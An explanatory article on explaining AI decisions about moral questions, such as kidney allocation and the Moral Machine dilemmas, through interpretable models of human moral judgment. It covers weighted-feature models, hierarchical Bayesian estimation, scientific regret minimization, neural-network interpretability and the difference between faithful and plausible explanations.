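# Explaining AI decisions on moral questions through interpretable models of human moral judgment

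## What would it mean for an AI to explain a moral decision through a model of human judgment?

More patients need a kidney than there are donated kidneys, so somebody has to decide who receives the next one. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the national registry and designs the allocation policies. Software already helps match donors with patients and estimate how much each patient would benefit from a transplant. Besides medical judgments, this work involves moral questions, such as whether a patient's children, criminal record, or years already spent waiting should count.

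Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Patient A would gain ten years of life from it and has no dependents. Patient B would gain six years and has two dependents. An AI system recommends B, and A's family asks why. Some researchers propose that the system should use a *model of moral judgment* to reach its decision, or at least to explain it. Such a model is a formal procedure that takes a description of a case and returns the judgment expected from a particular person or group. The facts that may count morally (life-years gained, number of dependents) are the model's *features*. In the simplest models, each feature has a *weight*, a number for how strongly it counts for or against a patient. A model is *interpretable* if people can read and check its steps themselves, without a second tool to explain them. The system would then answer A's family by putting the model's arithmetic into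 words.

### The proposal and the argument for it

In an early paper, *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) asked how to design AI that learns moral values from limited contact with people and makes decisions with "explicable processes". Their cases came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They objected that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, often needs millions of labelled examples and produces systems that critics call black boxes because nobody can follow how they reach an output. People learn from far fewer examples and can usually give reasons for their decisions. Kim and colleagues therefore described each choice as a trade-off between weights on features such as being young, being old or being a doctor, and offered those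 weights as a readable explanation of how a decision is reached.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) work on kidney allocation. They want the model to be *cognitively faithful*, meaning that it follows the steps a person uses to reach a judgment as well as predicting the result. They call such models essential for any use of AI in moral domains, because people expect an AI to justify its moral decisions much as a human would. They base their claim about this expectation on Lima and colleagues' 2021 study of AI-assisted bail decisions.

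Neither paper lays the argument out as premises, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People must be able to check moral decisions.
2. They check a moral decision by looking for considerations that they recognise as morally relevant.
3. A readable model of human judgment supplies those considerations, along with how much each one counted.

An AI that decides through such a model would therefore give people decisions they can check.

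The demand for checking is easy to defend in the kidney case because no later event reveals who should have had the kidney, whereas a doctor can compare a forecast of a patient's survival with what happens to the patient. Cousins and colleagues point out that without such a "ground truth", users must understand and evaluate how a model decides in order to validate it. Members of the public seem to want this kind of control too. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people in the United States about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful there, and seventeen wanted cautious use with significant human oversight. Several wanted a human to make the final decision, and that person would need some account of how the AI reached its recommendation.

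The claim about how people check is psychological and has less support. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which studies how far people shift their moral judgments towards a machine's, lists three things an AI's explanation may do in a moral decision. It may give people information to evaluate against their own moral reasoning, which the argument depends on. It may also show transparency, and it may make the machine seem more human than it is, in which case people could accept the explanation without evaluating it.

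The interviews at least show what people would check if they read such an explanation. Without prompting, almost all of the twenty participants brought up age, and almost all said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently from the participant. A list of features and weights partly addresses that worry, since a reader can see whether race is on it and how much dependents count.

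If the builders of a model of human judgment choose features that people themselves bring up, the model is almost guaranteed to supply considerations that people recognise. But a familiar consideration can still be a bad one, so showing that it is also a *normative reason*, one that really counts in favour of the decision, requires a separate argument. Using recognisable considerations also doesn't guarantee that readers will understand what they are shown. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability of their models still needs validation in studies with real users.

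### How choices become scores

People may not be able to state their weights precisely when asked. In a study that came close to asking for them, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how one might decide, and many picked the one that gives each feature a priority weight and adds the weights up. In the follow-up discussion, these participants could say which features mattered more to them but could not give precise numbers.

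Researchers usually infer the weights from behaviour. *Preference elicitation* means learning what someone values from their choices in a series of cases. Usually these are pairwise choices, in which the participant picks one of two options described by the same features. In one of the two kidney studies that supplied data to Cousins and colleagues, fifteen participants compared patients by number of dependents, life-years gained, alcoholic drinks per day and number of crimes committed. Participants didn't have to state any weights, because a fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

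The procedure needs a rule that connects weights to choices. A standard one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Each option gets a score, and the probability of choosing A depends only on how far A's score lies above or below B's:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probabilities for A and B still add up to 1 if they swap places, so the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. In the simplest version, which Kim and colleagues use, an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

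As an invented example with the two patients from above, suppose the fitting procedure returned a weight of 0.2 per life-year gained and 0.5 per dependent.

| | Life-years gained | Dependents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 2.0 |
| Patient B | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2.2 |

A's score minus B's is −0.2. Applying the logistic function to this difference gives a probability of about 0.45 that the person chooses A and about 0.55 that they choose B.

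A system that follows the higher score gives the kidney to B, and the table gives the explanation. A would gain four more years than B, which counts 0.8 in A's favour. B has two dependents and A has none, which counts 1.0 in B's favour. B is therefore ahead by a narrow margin of 0.2.

If the family objects to the decision, they can also work out which number they dispute. At these weights, one dependent counts as much as two and a half years of life. Someone who finds that too generous can lower the weight on dependents and recalculate. At 0.4 per dependent the two patients tie, and at 0.3 the kidney goes to A.

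The 0.45 is a prediction about people, and it does not mean that A deserves a 45 per cent chance of the kidney. It also indicates how hard the case is. Kim and colleagues analysed 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors to the Moral Machine and found that people took longer over scenarios where their model's probability was close to 0.5. A hospital still has to decide how to handle a near-tie, for example by following the higher score or handing the case to a committee, because the model's weights don't determine this.

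### Faithful to the machine or faithful to the person

Writers in this field use the word "faithful" for two quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

An explanation can be faithful to the AI's reasoning without being faithful to the human reasoning it models, and vice versa. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the system's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A *faithful explanation* in this sense reports what actually determined the AI's decision. A cognitively faithful model correctly represents the steps by which the person reaches a judgment.

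In the invented example, if the system computes with 0.2 and 0.5, the explanation read off the table is perfectly faithful to the system. But suppose the person whose choices supplied the weights considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, and gave having some a value of 1.0. Three of the twenty people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed treated dependents this way; one of them did not want to weigh the suffering of two children who lose a parent against that of one. For this person, B still scores 1.2 plus 1.0, or 2.2, and the probability of choosing A is still 0.45, so the model predicts the person correctly even though it misdescribes how they decide.

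The model's error appears only with a different patient. If B has one dependent instead of two, the weighted sum falls to 1.7 and the model favours A with probability 0.57, but the person still scores B at 2.2 and leans towards B. Researchers have built two-stage models to capture shortcuts of this kind. Keswani and colleagues conclude more generally that interpretability "by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making". Conversely, a model could reproduce every step of a person's thinking and still explain nothing about a decision that some other computation produced.

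The two demands also call for different evidence. To find out whether a model is faithful to a person, researchers need people's choices and preferably their accounts of how they made them. Asking people can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the AI system. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation can only measure its plausibility, since anyone who understood the system well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Some researchers had applied it to attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that set how much each word of the input contributes, but later work cast doubt on whether attention shows what drove the output.

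Anyone can check an explanation of a model with two features and two weights by doing the sum. This is much harder for large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating the faithfulness of explanations for these models as an open problem, because researchers can only test faithfulness by proxy, the proxies rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

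### Where the model sits

Whether A's family gets a faithful answer depends more on how the model of moral judgment is used than on how good it is. It can be used in three ways.

**The model makes the decision.** The model takes the patients' records as numbers and computes two scores, and the higher score determines the decision. The computation is therefore also the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building systems this way wherever decisions deeply affect people's lives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

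Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, the difference in accuracy between readable models and others is often insignificant, contrary to the usual objection that readable models predict less well. The kidney data support this. Cousins and colleagues compared several kinds of model on each participant's choices. Logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through the logistic function, predicted 90 per cent of choices correctly in one study and 89 per cent in the other, while a neural network predicted 89 and 86 per cent. However, these were survey questions with four or five features, and someone had already decided which facts about a patient to include.

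Some models called interpretable don't belong here. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small neural network of about 104,000 parameters that predicts Moral Machine choices with 77 per cent accuracy. To find out how it does so, the researchers have to use separate tools to intervene on its inputs and probe its internal circuits, and then interpret the results.

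**When a case is described in prose, as real cases often are, a language model can extract the features from which a model of moral judgment produces a decision.** *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, COMETH, built using 300 short scenarios that 101 participants judged as deserving blame, support or neither. A language model draws up a list of yes-or-no features, and learned weights on those features place each scenario in one of several groups of scenarios that people judged alike. COMETH then predicts the most common judgment in the group with the highest score. One scenario, in which a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, scores 1.02 for one group and 0.74 for the runner-up.

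The explanation faithfully shows how the features led to the judgment, but not how the language model picked those features from the story. This matters in the published example, where the features marked as present include "Armed attacker", although the scenario as printed does not mention that the stranger had a weapon. The weights would not reveal this discrepancy, but a reader can notice it by comparing the list of features with the story. That is an advantage over a system that goes from story to verdict in one step.

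**Another system makes the decision, and the model is used only to explain it.** Suppose the hospital uses a large neural network to choose between patients, and it picks B. Staff then run the model of moral judgment on the same pair, find that it also favours B, and tell A's family that B's two dependents were the deciding factor. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning that the account of the decision was produced afterwards, by a process other than the one that made the decision.

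Two procedures can reach the same answer in different ways. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the outputs of a tool that doesn't. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

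The same thing could happen with the kidney. The network might have picked B because B is younger, and younger patients might more often have dependents. The model of moral judgment would then agree with the network on most pairs but give the wrong reason each time. We can test this by entering B again with no dependents and changing nothing else. The model of moral judgment then scores B at 1.2 and switches to A, with a probability of 0.69. If the network still picks B, the dependents did not determine its original choice.

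High agreement between the readable model and the network does not solve the problem. Rudin notes that an explanation model which matches the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and that a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. If the readable model matched the network on every pair, and for the same reasons, the hospital could let the readable model decide instead.

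An unfaithful explanation is a bigger problem for a model of human judgment than for most post-hoc tools. The model is appealing because it uses considerations people recognise and accept, but that also means its explanations would sound reasonable whatever the network had actually done. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who believes the explanation reflects how the system reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

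The hospital can use the commentary honestly if it labels it correctly. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. In the kidney case, staff could tell the family that people with these weights would lean slightly towards B, mostly because of the dependents. That claim about people may well be true. Knowing when the network and the model disagree would also help the hospital, since a human should look at those cases. But the family asked why the system chose B, and somebody has to examine the network to answer that.

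## How are the weights people give to moral considerations learned and read as reasons?

The kidney example used invented weights. To estimate real ones, researchers need many choices in which the features vary independently. If the younger patient in every pair were also the one with dependents, researchers could not tell from the choices whether people favour youth or parenthood. The largest collection of moral choices avoids this problem because a computer assembled the cases at random.

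### The Moral Machine data

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe this collection in *The Moral Machine experiment*. They put the Moral Machine online as a kind of game, and it gathered 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the self-driving car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Twenty characters can appear in the groups, including a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

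A session has thirteen scenarios. Twelve come from six types, two of each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large people, and people of higher social status against people of lower status. The thirteenth can contain any mixture of characters. The program also separately varies which group the car would have to swerve to spare, whether one group is inside the car, and who is crossing against the signal. Awad and colleagues calculate that the six types allow about 1.4 million different match-ups of characters, and about 26 million different scenarios when these variations are included.

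To measure the influence of an attribute, Awad and colleagues compare how often visitors spared characters who had it with how often they spared characters who had its opposite, averaging over everything else that varied. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, so they spared the young about three times out of four. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong, while the preference for women was weak. Nearly half a million visitors answered a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the preferences, although they found substantial differences between countries.

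Averages like these are of little help when considerations conflict, for example when sparing a girl crossing against the signal means killing two old men crossing legally. Predicting that choice requires a model that combines the considerations.

### Learning one person's weights from a few choices

Kim and colleagues add up weighted features and put the difference between the two sides through the logistic function, as in the kidney example. Before that, they break each character down into features. A female doctor counts once under "female" and once under "doctor". They record this in a table of zeros and ones, A, which has 18 rows for features and 24 columns for characters and circumstances such as a red light. If Θ is the list of who is saved and w the list of weights, then the score of an outcome is

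u(Θ) = w · AΘ

When a visitor saves a female doctor instead of a man, the model learns something about how this visitor values doctors, and it can apply that to male doctors too. This requires assuming that being a female doctor counts for exactly as much as being female plus being a doctor. The assumption seems to help, at least for prediction, because with one set of weights for all visitors, weights on features predicted choices better than weights on whole characters.

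Thirteen choices are still far too few to determine eighteen weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate everybody's weights together in a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, which is a distribution of the values that seem plausible before the data come in, and revises it in light of the data. Here the prior for each person comes from the group they belong to:

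w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

People's weights follow a bell curve around their group's average weights, w_g. The matrix Σ_g describes how widely members of the group differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. Someone who cares a lot about infants probably also cares about pregnant women, so a choice that involves an infant shifts the estimates of both weights. The model learns w_g, Σ_g and the individual weights from the same choices.

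Suppose, for example, that a visitor's choices alone suggest a weight of 2.0 on being a doctor, but so few of them involved doctors that the standard error is 1. The group's average weight is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across its members. The estimate combines the two weights, counting each in proportion to one over its squared spread, which is 1 for the visitor's choices and 4 for the group. This gives roughly (1 × 2.0 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.72. As the visitor makes more choices about doctors, the standard error shrinks and the estimate moves towards the weight suggested by their own choices.

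Kim and colleagues tested the approach on samples of 4 to 128 visitors who had completed a session. They gave the model each visitor's first eight choices and had it predict the other five. The model became more accurate as the sample grew. A version that treated every visitor separately did not improve, because it could not learn from other people's choices. They report these accuracies only as curves on a graph, so the result is best taken as a comparison between models.

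Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questions the use of a normal distribution to model how people's values vary within a group. A normal distribution has thin tails, so the model gives almost no probability to a person having values far from the group's, and it pulls estimates of such a person's values towards the group average. Sivill sees no conclusive evidence that people's moral beliefs cluster around a group value, and suspects that Kim and colleagues chose their priors mainly because they were practical.

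The objection matters for explanation as well as accuracy. Suppose the modeller in the invented example assumes that group members' weights vary with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5. The visitor's same choices then give a weight of 1.68 on being a doctor, more than twice the earlier 0.72. So telling the visitor "you give doctors a weight of 0.72" partly reports the modeller's assumption about how much people differ.

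Sivill tried two looser priors. One was a half-Cauchy distribution for the spread, which allows members of a group to differ a great deal if the data support it. The other replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails make people far from the group average less improbable. The half-Cauchy prior significantly improved accuracy. Using both produced the best single result but was less consistent across subsets of the data. However, Sivill ran these tests on a German experiment in which people driving a virtual car had to steer into one group of figures or another. The hierarchical model predicted 82 per cent of those choices, but they involved only six kinds of character. How much the normal prior reduces accuracy on the Moral Machine data remains unknown.

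The German participants had also rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others. When Sivill built these ratings into the prior for each person, accuracy rose to 85.5 per cent, with a lot of variation between subsets. This suggests that people's stated principles contain information missing from a couple of dozen choices. But the participants rated the statements after the drive, so they may have fitted their principles to what they had just done.

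Choosing features became another difficulty when Sivill moved on to twenty dilemmas that were more varied, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, and needed one set of features to describe them all. Accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven and then fell, and with eleven the fitting procedure failed. A better prior doesn't solve the problem of choosing features. If the modeller has left out a consideration that people use, its influence will show up in the weights of other features or not at all.

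### Using a neural network to find what is missing

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes a way to discover missing considerations. Their preprint *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), published as a journal article under the same title in 2020, develops it more fully. Both papers use only the Moral Machine dilemmas in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians.

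The researchers start with a readable model with a weight for each of the twenty characters and two principles: a penalty for the side that the car would have to swerve to save, and a penalty for pedestrians who are crossing illegally. They also train a neural network on the same choices. Nobody can read the network's steps, but it can pick up any combination of features that helps it predict. The researchers look for the dilemmas where the two models disagree most, work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add the missing principle to the readable model. They then refit that model and repeat the search.

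In one dilemma, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, while a cat is crossing legally on the other side. Of the visitors who saw it, 78 per cent saved the woman. The network predicted 80 per cent, but the readable model predicted only 41, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Several other dilemmas on which the two models disagreed widely involved a choice between a human who was breaking the law and an animal that wasn't, and in each of them people mostly saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the model needed a further principle favouring humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

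Comparing the readable model directly with people's choices, without the network, can mistake bad data for a missing principle. In the dilemma with the largest gap between the two, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and on the other side are a dog and three cats. Over 99 per cent of 649 judgments chose to kill the four people, but in 44 similar dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues found, only 11 to 26 per cent of participants killed the humans. They treat the odd result as noise. Ordinary sampling variation could hardly produce it in 649 judgments, so a likelier cause is something like one person or program repeatedly clicking the same answer. (Sivill raises a related worry, that visitors to an online game may get bored or not take it seriously.) Whatever the cause, adding a principle to explain this dilemma would make the model worse. The network, which had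 learned from the similar dilemmas, predicted that 17 per cent would kill the humans.

The general argument is a short piece of algebra. Let f be the true tendency of people to choose one side in a given dilemma, g the readable model's prediction, and y the recorded data, which equal f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared gap between data and model is

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

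The researcher wants to see f − g, the real error, but the noise is mixed in with it. Picking out the largest gaps makes this worse, because the more dilemmas there are, the more extreme the noisiest of them will be. Now replace the data with the network's prediction, f̂:

average of (f̂ − g)² = average of (f − g)² + average of [2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

Comparing the readable model with the network's predictions, rather than with people's judgments, replaces the noise in those judgments with the network's own error, f̂ − f. The network is therefore the better guide once the mean of (f̂ − f)² is smaller than the noise variance, σ². Agrawal and colleagues call the method *scientific regret minimization* because it counts only avoidable errors against the readable model.

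The method needs a lot of data. A network trained on few choices makes large errors, and a researcher who trusted it would add principles that people don't hold. Nobody can observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues use a rule of thumb: they start trusting the network when it predicts better than the readable model. On the Moral Machine data, this happened at around 100,000 judgments. The kidney studies are far smaller, and there the network did slightly worse than logistic regression, so researchers could not have used it to find out what the readable kidney models were missing.

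The usual statistical methods for keeping a model simple also fail on large datasets. The Akaike information criterion is a standard score that penalises a model for each parameter, but with millions of judgments, even a tiny gain in fit per judgment outweighs the penalty. The network scored better than the starting model, even though it has over three thousand parameters and the starting model has twenty-two.

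### How much the extra principles add

In the first paper, which used 12.5 million judgments, the readable model initially predicted 76.3 per cent of held-out choices and the network 77.4 per cent. Adding six principles, one for each scenario type, raised the readable model to 77.1 per cent. In the second paper, which used 15.2 million judgments, the readable model rose from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent over four rounds, matching the network.

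Agrawal and colleagues compared this with a more mechanical approach, in which a program started from every two-way and three-way combination of the original features and discarded those that did not help. It began with 1,562 features and never got above 75.9 per cent. The pattern "all the humans are on one side and all the animals on the other" is not among the pairs and triples because it depends on all twenty characters at once, though a person can see it immediately by looking at a handful of dilemmas.

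These small gains in overall accuracy understate what the principles contribute. A principle about humans and animals, for example, makes no difference in the many scenarios that don't set one against the other. Where it does apply, it can move a prediction from 41 per cent to about 80, and an explanation that left it out would give the wrong reasons for the decision.

The first six principles match the six scenario types that Awad and colleagues built into their generator. Visitors never saw the types listed, and Agrawal and colleagues take the match to mean that people notice such contrasts for themselves. This is plausible, but the generator also produced a great many dilemmas in which two groups differed only in, say, age. Groups in real accidents, like real kidney patients, would rarely differ in only one way, so a principle for dilemmas about age alone might rarely apply outside the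 game.

Later rounds suggested subtler effects. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants.

The first concerns criminals. The readable model had started to make errors when the humans in a humans-against-animals dilemma were criminals, because people did not favour them as they favoured other humans. In the experiment, participants choosing between a dog and a person saved criminals 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the circumstances, and homeless, old or ordinary adult men 79 to 91 per cent of the time. All eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers call this weaker preference for saving criminals *criminal dehumanization*.

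The second effect, *age of responsibility*, is about children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, visitors excused a boy crossing alone more readily than a boy crossing with an adult. When the car was heading for the boy and the alternative was to hit an old man, 64 per cent saved the boy if he was alone. If each side also had another adult, 52 per cent saved the boy's side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people do not expect a child to know better. In their experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were significant, which they count as support. Yet in the preprint's table of results the difference runs the other way, with 64 per cent saving the boy alone and 71 per cent saving him with the adult. Either two columns of the table were swapped or the new participants reversed the pattern. This effect is less secure than the other two because the test they used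 detects a difference in either direction, so a significant result doesn't show which explanation is right.

The third effect appears when there is no crossing signal, so it is unclear whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people saved them at a rate midway between those for legal and illegal crossing. They saved men and large people almost as rarely as if those pedestrians were crossing illegally. In the experiment, participants saved a man in the car's path 14 per cent of the time when there was no signal, while the midpoint was 25 per cent. All the predictions about this effect held. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people first lean towards sparing one of the two and then resolve the uncertainty about fault to fit that preference.

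Hardly anyone would give that last effect as a reason for a decision. The method finds whatever influences people's choices, including factors they might reject if they saw them written down. This is useful for checking a model before a hospital uses it, but it doesn't establish whether such an influence could ever justify a decision.

### Reading two hundred weights

Agrawal and colleagues call their final model entirely interpretable because they publish every feature and its weight. But by the fourth round the model has more than two hundred weights, since each new principle comes with variations for the car's position and the crossing signal, and the weights are misleading when read one at a time. For example, the model favors an old man well over a dog when the two are in conflict, even though the dog's own weight is higher (0.333 against 0.271), because a separate principle with a weight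 of 1.034 applies whenever humans face animals. In those same dilemmas, humans who cross legally get a weight of −0.653, which on its own looks like a penalty for obeying the signal. Presumably it corrects the general weight on the crossing signal, 1.115, which is too large for dilemmas where people mostly save the human regardless of the signal.

A reason that people can understand often corresponds to a group of weights, which a system would have to add up before presenting. In a dilemma between an old man and a dog, it could report the total weight given to being human and the total given to the signal. These totals are easy to compute, but someone has to decide which weights belong together, and that choice affects how people interpret the explanation.

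A hospital might prefer to stop adding weights earlier. The starting model has 22 weights, and the version with six extra principles has 28. In the first paper, the 28-weight version was only 0.3 points behind the network. In the second paper, the last rounds added most of the two hundred weights but gained less than one point. A modeller who accepts slightly lower accuracy can therefore keep most of the readability, though it would be sensible to check which cases the simpler model gets wrong.

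More recently, *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) presented a method for automating core parts of cognitive modelling. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a study of non-moral choices between options with several attributes, in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed a strategy that might explain people's choices. The researchers turned this strategy into a formal model and refined it by comparing it with Centaur, a large model trained to predict human behaviour. For moral decisions, there is some reason to keep a person involved. Agrawal and colleagues argue that human judgment helps exclude features that predict well by accident, and they cite networks for reading medical scans that had learned to exploit details specific to particular hospitals.

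### Taking a small network apart

Researchers can try to read a network directly instead of building a readable model to match it. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra do this with their small network, a transformer with two layers. Most language models are also transformers. For each side of a dilemma, the network receives 23 entries, one for each kind of character or circumstance. Each entry encodes the kind, the number present and the side they are on.

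Unlike the Bradley-Terry rule, this design does not guarantee that swapping the two sides leaves the decision unchanged. Goel and colleagues noticed that the network's answers depended on the order, so they run every dilemma in both orders and average the results. Averaging makes the predictions consistent, but an explanation now has to cover two runs of the network.

They generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and estimated how much each character's presence on one side changed the network's probability of saving that side, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 0.12, a baby in a stroller by 0.11, a girl by 0.09 and a boy by 0.08. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06 and a homeless person by 0.04. The four characters that raised the probability most are the same four that visitors spared most often in Awad and colleagues' original analysis. The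 network has evidently learned the public's preferences, but the original analysis had already found them without interpreting a network.

Goel and colleagues also tried to locate these preferences in the network. They scored each attention head, a component that selects which entries the network combines, by how much its activity varied and how closely that activity tracked the network's bias. The preference against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. They suggest that engineers could use this to remove a particular bias by adjusting one head. But the score is based on a correlation, and they do not report testing this.

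Their test of individual neurons does intervene on the network. They first extracted a weight for each character from the network by comparing characters in pairs, then labelled each real scenario with the side that had the higher weighted sum. The network's choice matched this label 92.1 per cent of the time. They then searched the second layer for neurons that carried the weighted sum and selected 45 of the 256. Switching these off reduced agreement to 90.8 per cent, a loss of 1.2 points before rounding. Switching off 45 randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

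The 45 neurons therefore make a small contribution. Always guessing the more common label would produce 77.7 per cent agreement, and removing the neurons reduces the network's lead over that guess by only about a twelfth. The labels also come from the network itself rather than from people, so the test doesn't show that the neurons matter for predicting human choices.

The 92.1 per cent is arguably the more interesting result for explanation, because it means that a plain list of character weights reproduces most of what this network does. Someone explaining its decisions could start with the list and examine neurons only for the remaining 8 per cent or so, where the list gives the wrong answer.

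Locating an influence in a network is different from giving a reason that a person could weigh. A's or B's family could accept "She is pregnant", reject it or compare it with other considerations, but they couldn't do so with "Head 1 of the first layer responded to the criminal", although that might help an engineer. The effect sizes are closer to reasons because they concern recognisable people. But +0.12 is an average over thousands of artificial scenarios, and it does not show how much pregnancy counted in this case. With a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each consideration contributed to a case directly from the table.

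Goel and colleagues explain single cases by estimating how relevant each of the network's entries was to the decision. The network has an entry for every character, including those absent from the scenario. With three men on one side and three criminals on the other, the criminals receive a relevance of 0.27, which makes sense. Female and male doctors receive 0.03 each, more than the 0.01 for the men, even though there are no doctors in the scenario. Empty entries can still affect the computation, so this may well be an accurate report of the network's behaviour. But a person who wanted to contest the decision could not use a reason about doctors who aren't there.

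### Comparing the accuracies

The published figures give little evidence that the small transformer predicts people's moral judgments much better than the readable models do. If it did, it would be worth the effort of interpreting.

| Model | Data | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, first paper, 28 weights | 12.5 million judgments, pedestrians only | held-out fifth of the data | 77.1% |
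| Neural network in the same paper | same | same | 77.4% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, second paper, final readable model | 15.2 million judgments, pedestrians only | about a fifth of the dilemmas, none of them in the training data | 76.8% |
| Neural network in the same paper | same | same | 76.8% |
| Goel and colleagues, small transformer | 5.4 million judgments from visitors who answered the survey | 1.7 million unique scenarios kept out of training | 77.1% |

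The figures are not strictly comparable. Goel and colleagues report no restriction to pedestrians, so their network may have faced dilemmas with passengers that Agrawal and colleagues left out. Visitors who take the time to fill in a survey may also choose more carefully than others, which would make them easier to predict. Either factor could explain differences of a few tenths of a point between the papers. A fair comparison would train a 28-weight model on the transformer's data and test both on the same scenarios.

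Even then, neither could improve much. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the accuracy of looking up each dilemma in the data and always giving the majority's answer. This gets 80.4 per cent of the judgments right, and no model that uses only the dilemma could do better on those data. The figure is also inflated, because a dilemma that only one visitor judged counts as a perfect prediction. The remaining errors come from people giving different answers to the same dilemma, so reducing them would take a model that uses information about the person choosing, as Kim and colleagues' does.

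## Can a model follow the rules and shortcuts that a person uses?

The readable models described so far predict a judgment by adding up weighted features, but people may reach the same judgment differently. Keswani and colleagues interviewed their twenty participants about how they decided, and many described cut-offs, tie-breakers, and features that count only in certain circumstances. Cousins and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, then built a model that can represent such rules. They wanted it to be cognitively faithful as well as accurate.

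### How twenty people chose

The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was designing new rules for allocating kidneys. After saying which facts about a patient should count, they talked through three choices, each between two patients. The patients could differ in life-years gained, dependents, obesity, weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In one choice, the researchers made two features that the participant considered relevant conflict. The other two choices were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study, in which many people had changed their answers when asked the same question again. The participants disagreed with each other on both, with fourteen of the twenty choosing patient A in one and twelve in the other.

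Ten participants treated a feature non-linearly, for example by using a threshold. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Four considered waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told all participants is how long patients on dialysis live on average.

Participants also simplified their choices by ignoring some features. Seven dismissed features on which the two patients differed only slightly. One of them ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year gap in life expectancy. Another participant put years of life first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". When a choice was hard, eight people based it on a single prominent feature, while four gave each patient points. One of these four counted three points for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents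 and years of life mattered more anyway.

For some people, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that a patient's dependents matter only when the dependents are young, or when the patient is young enough that the dependents probably are too. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third choice than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike on every other feature.

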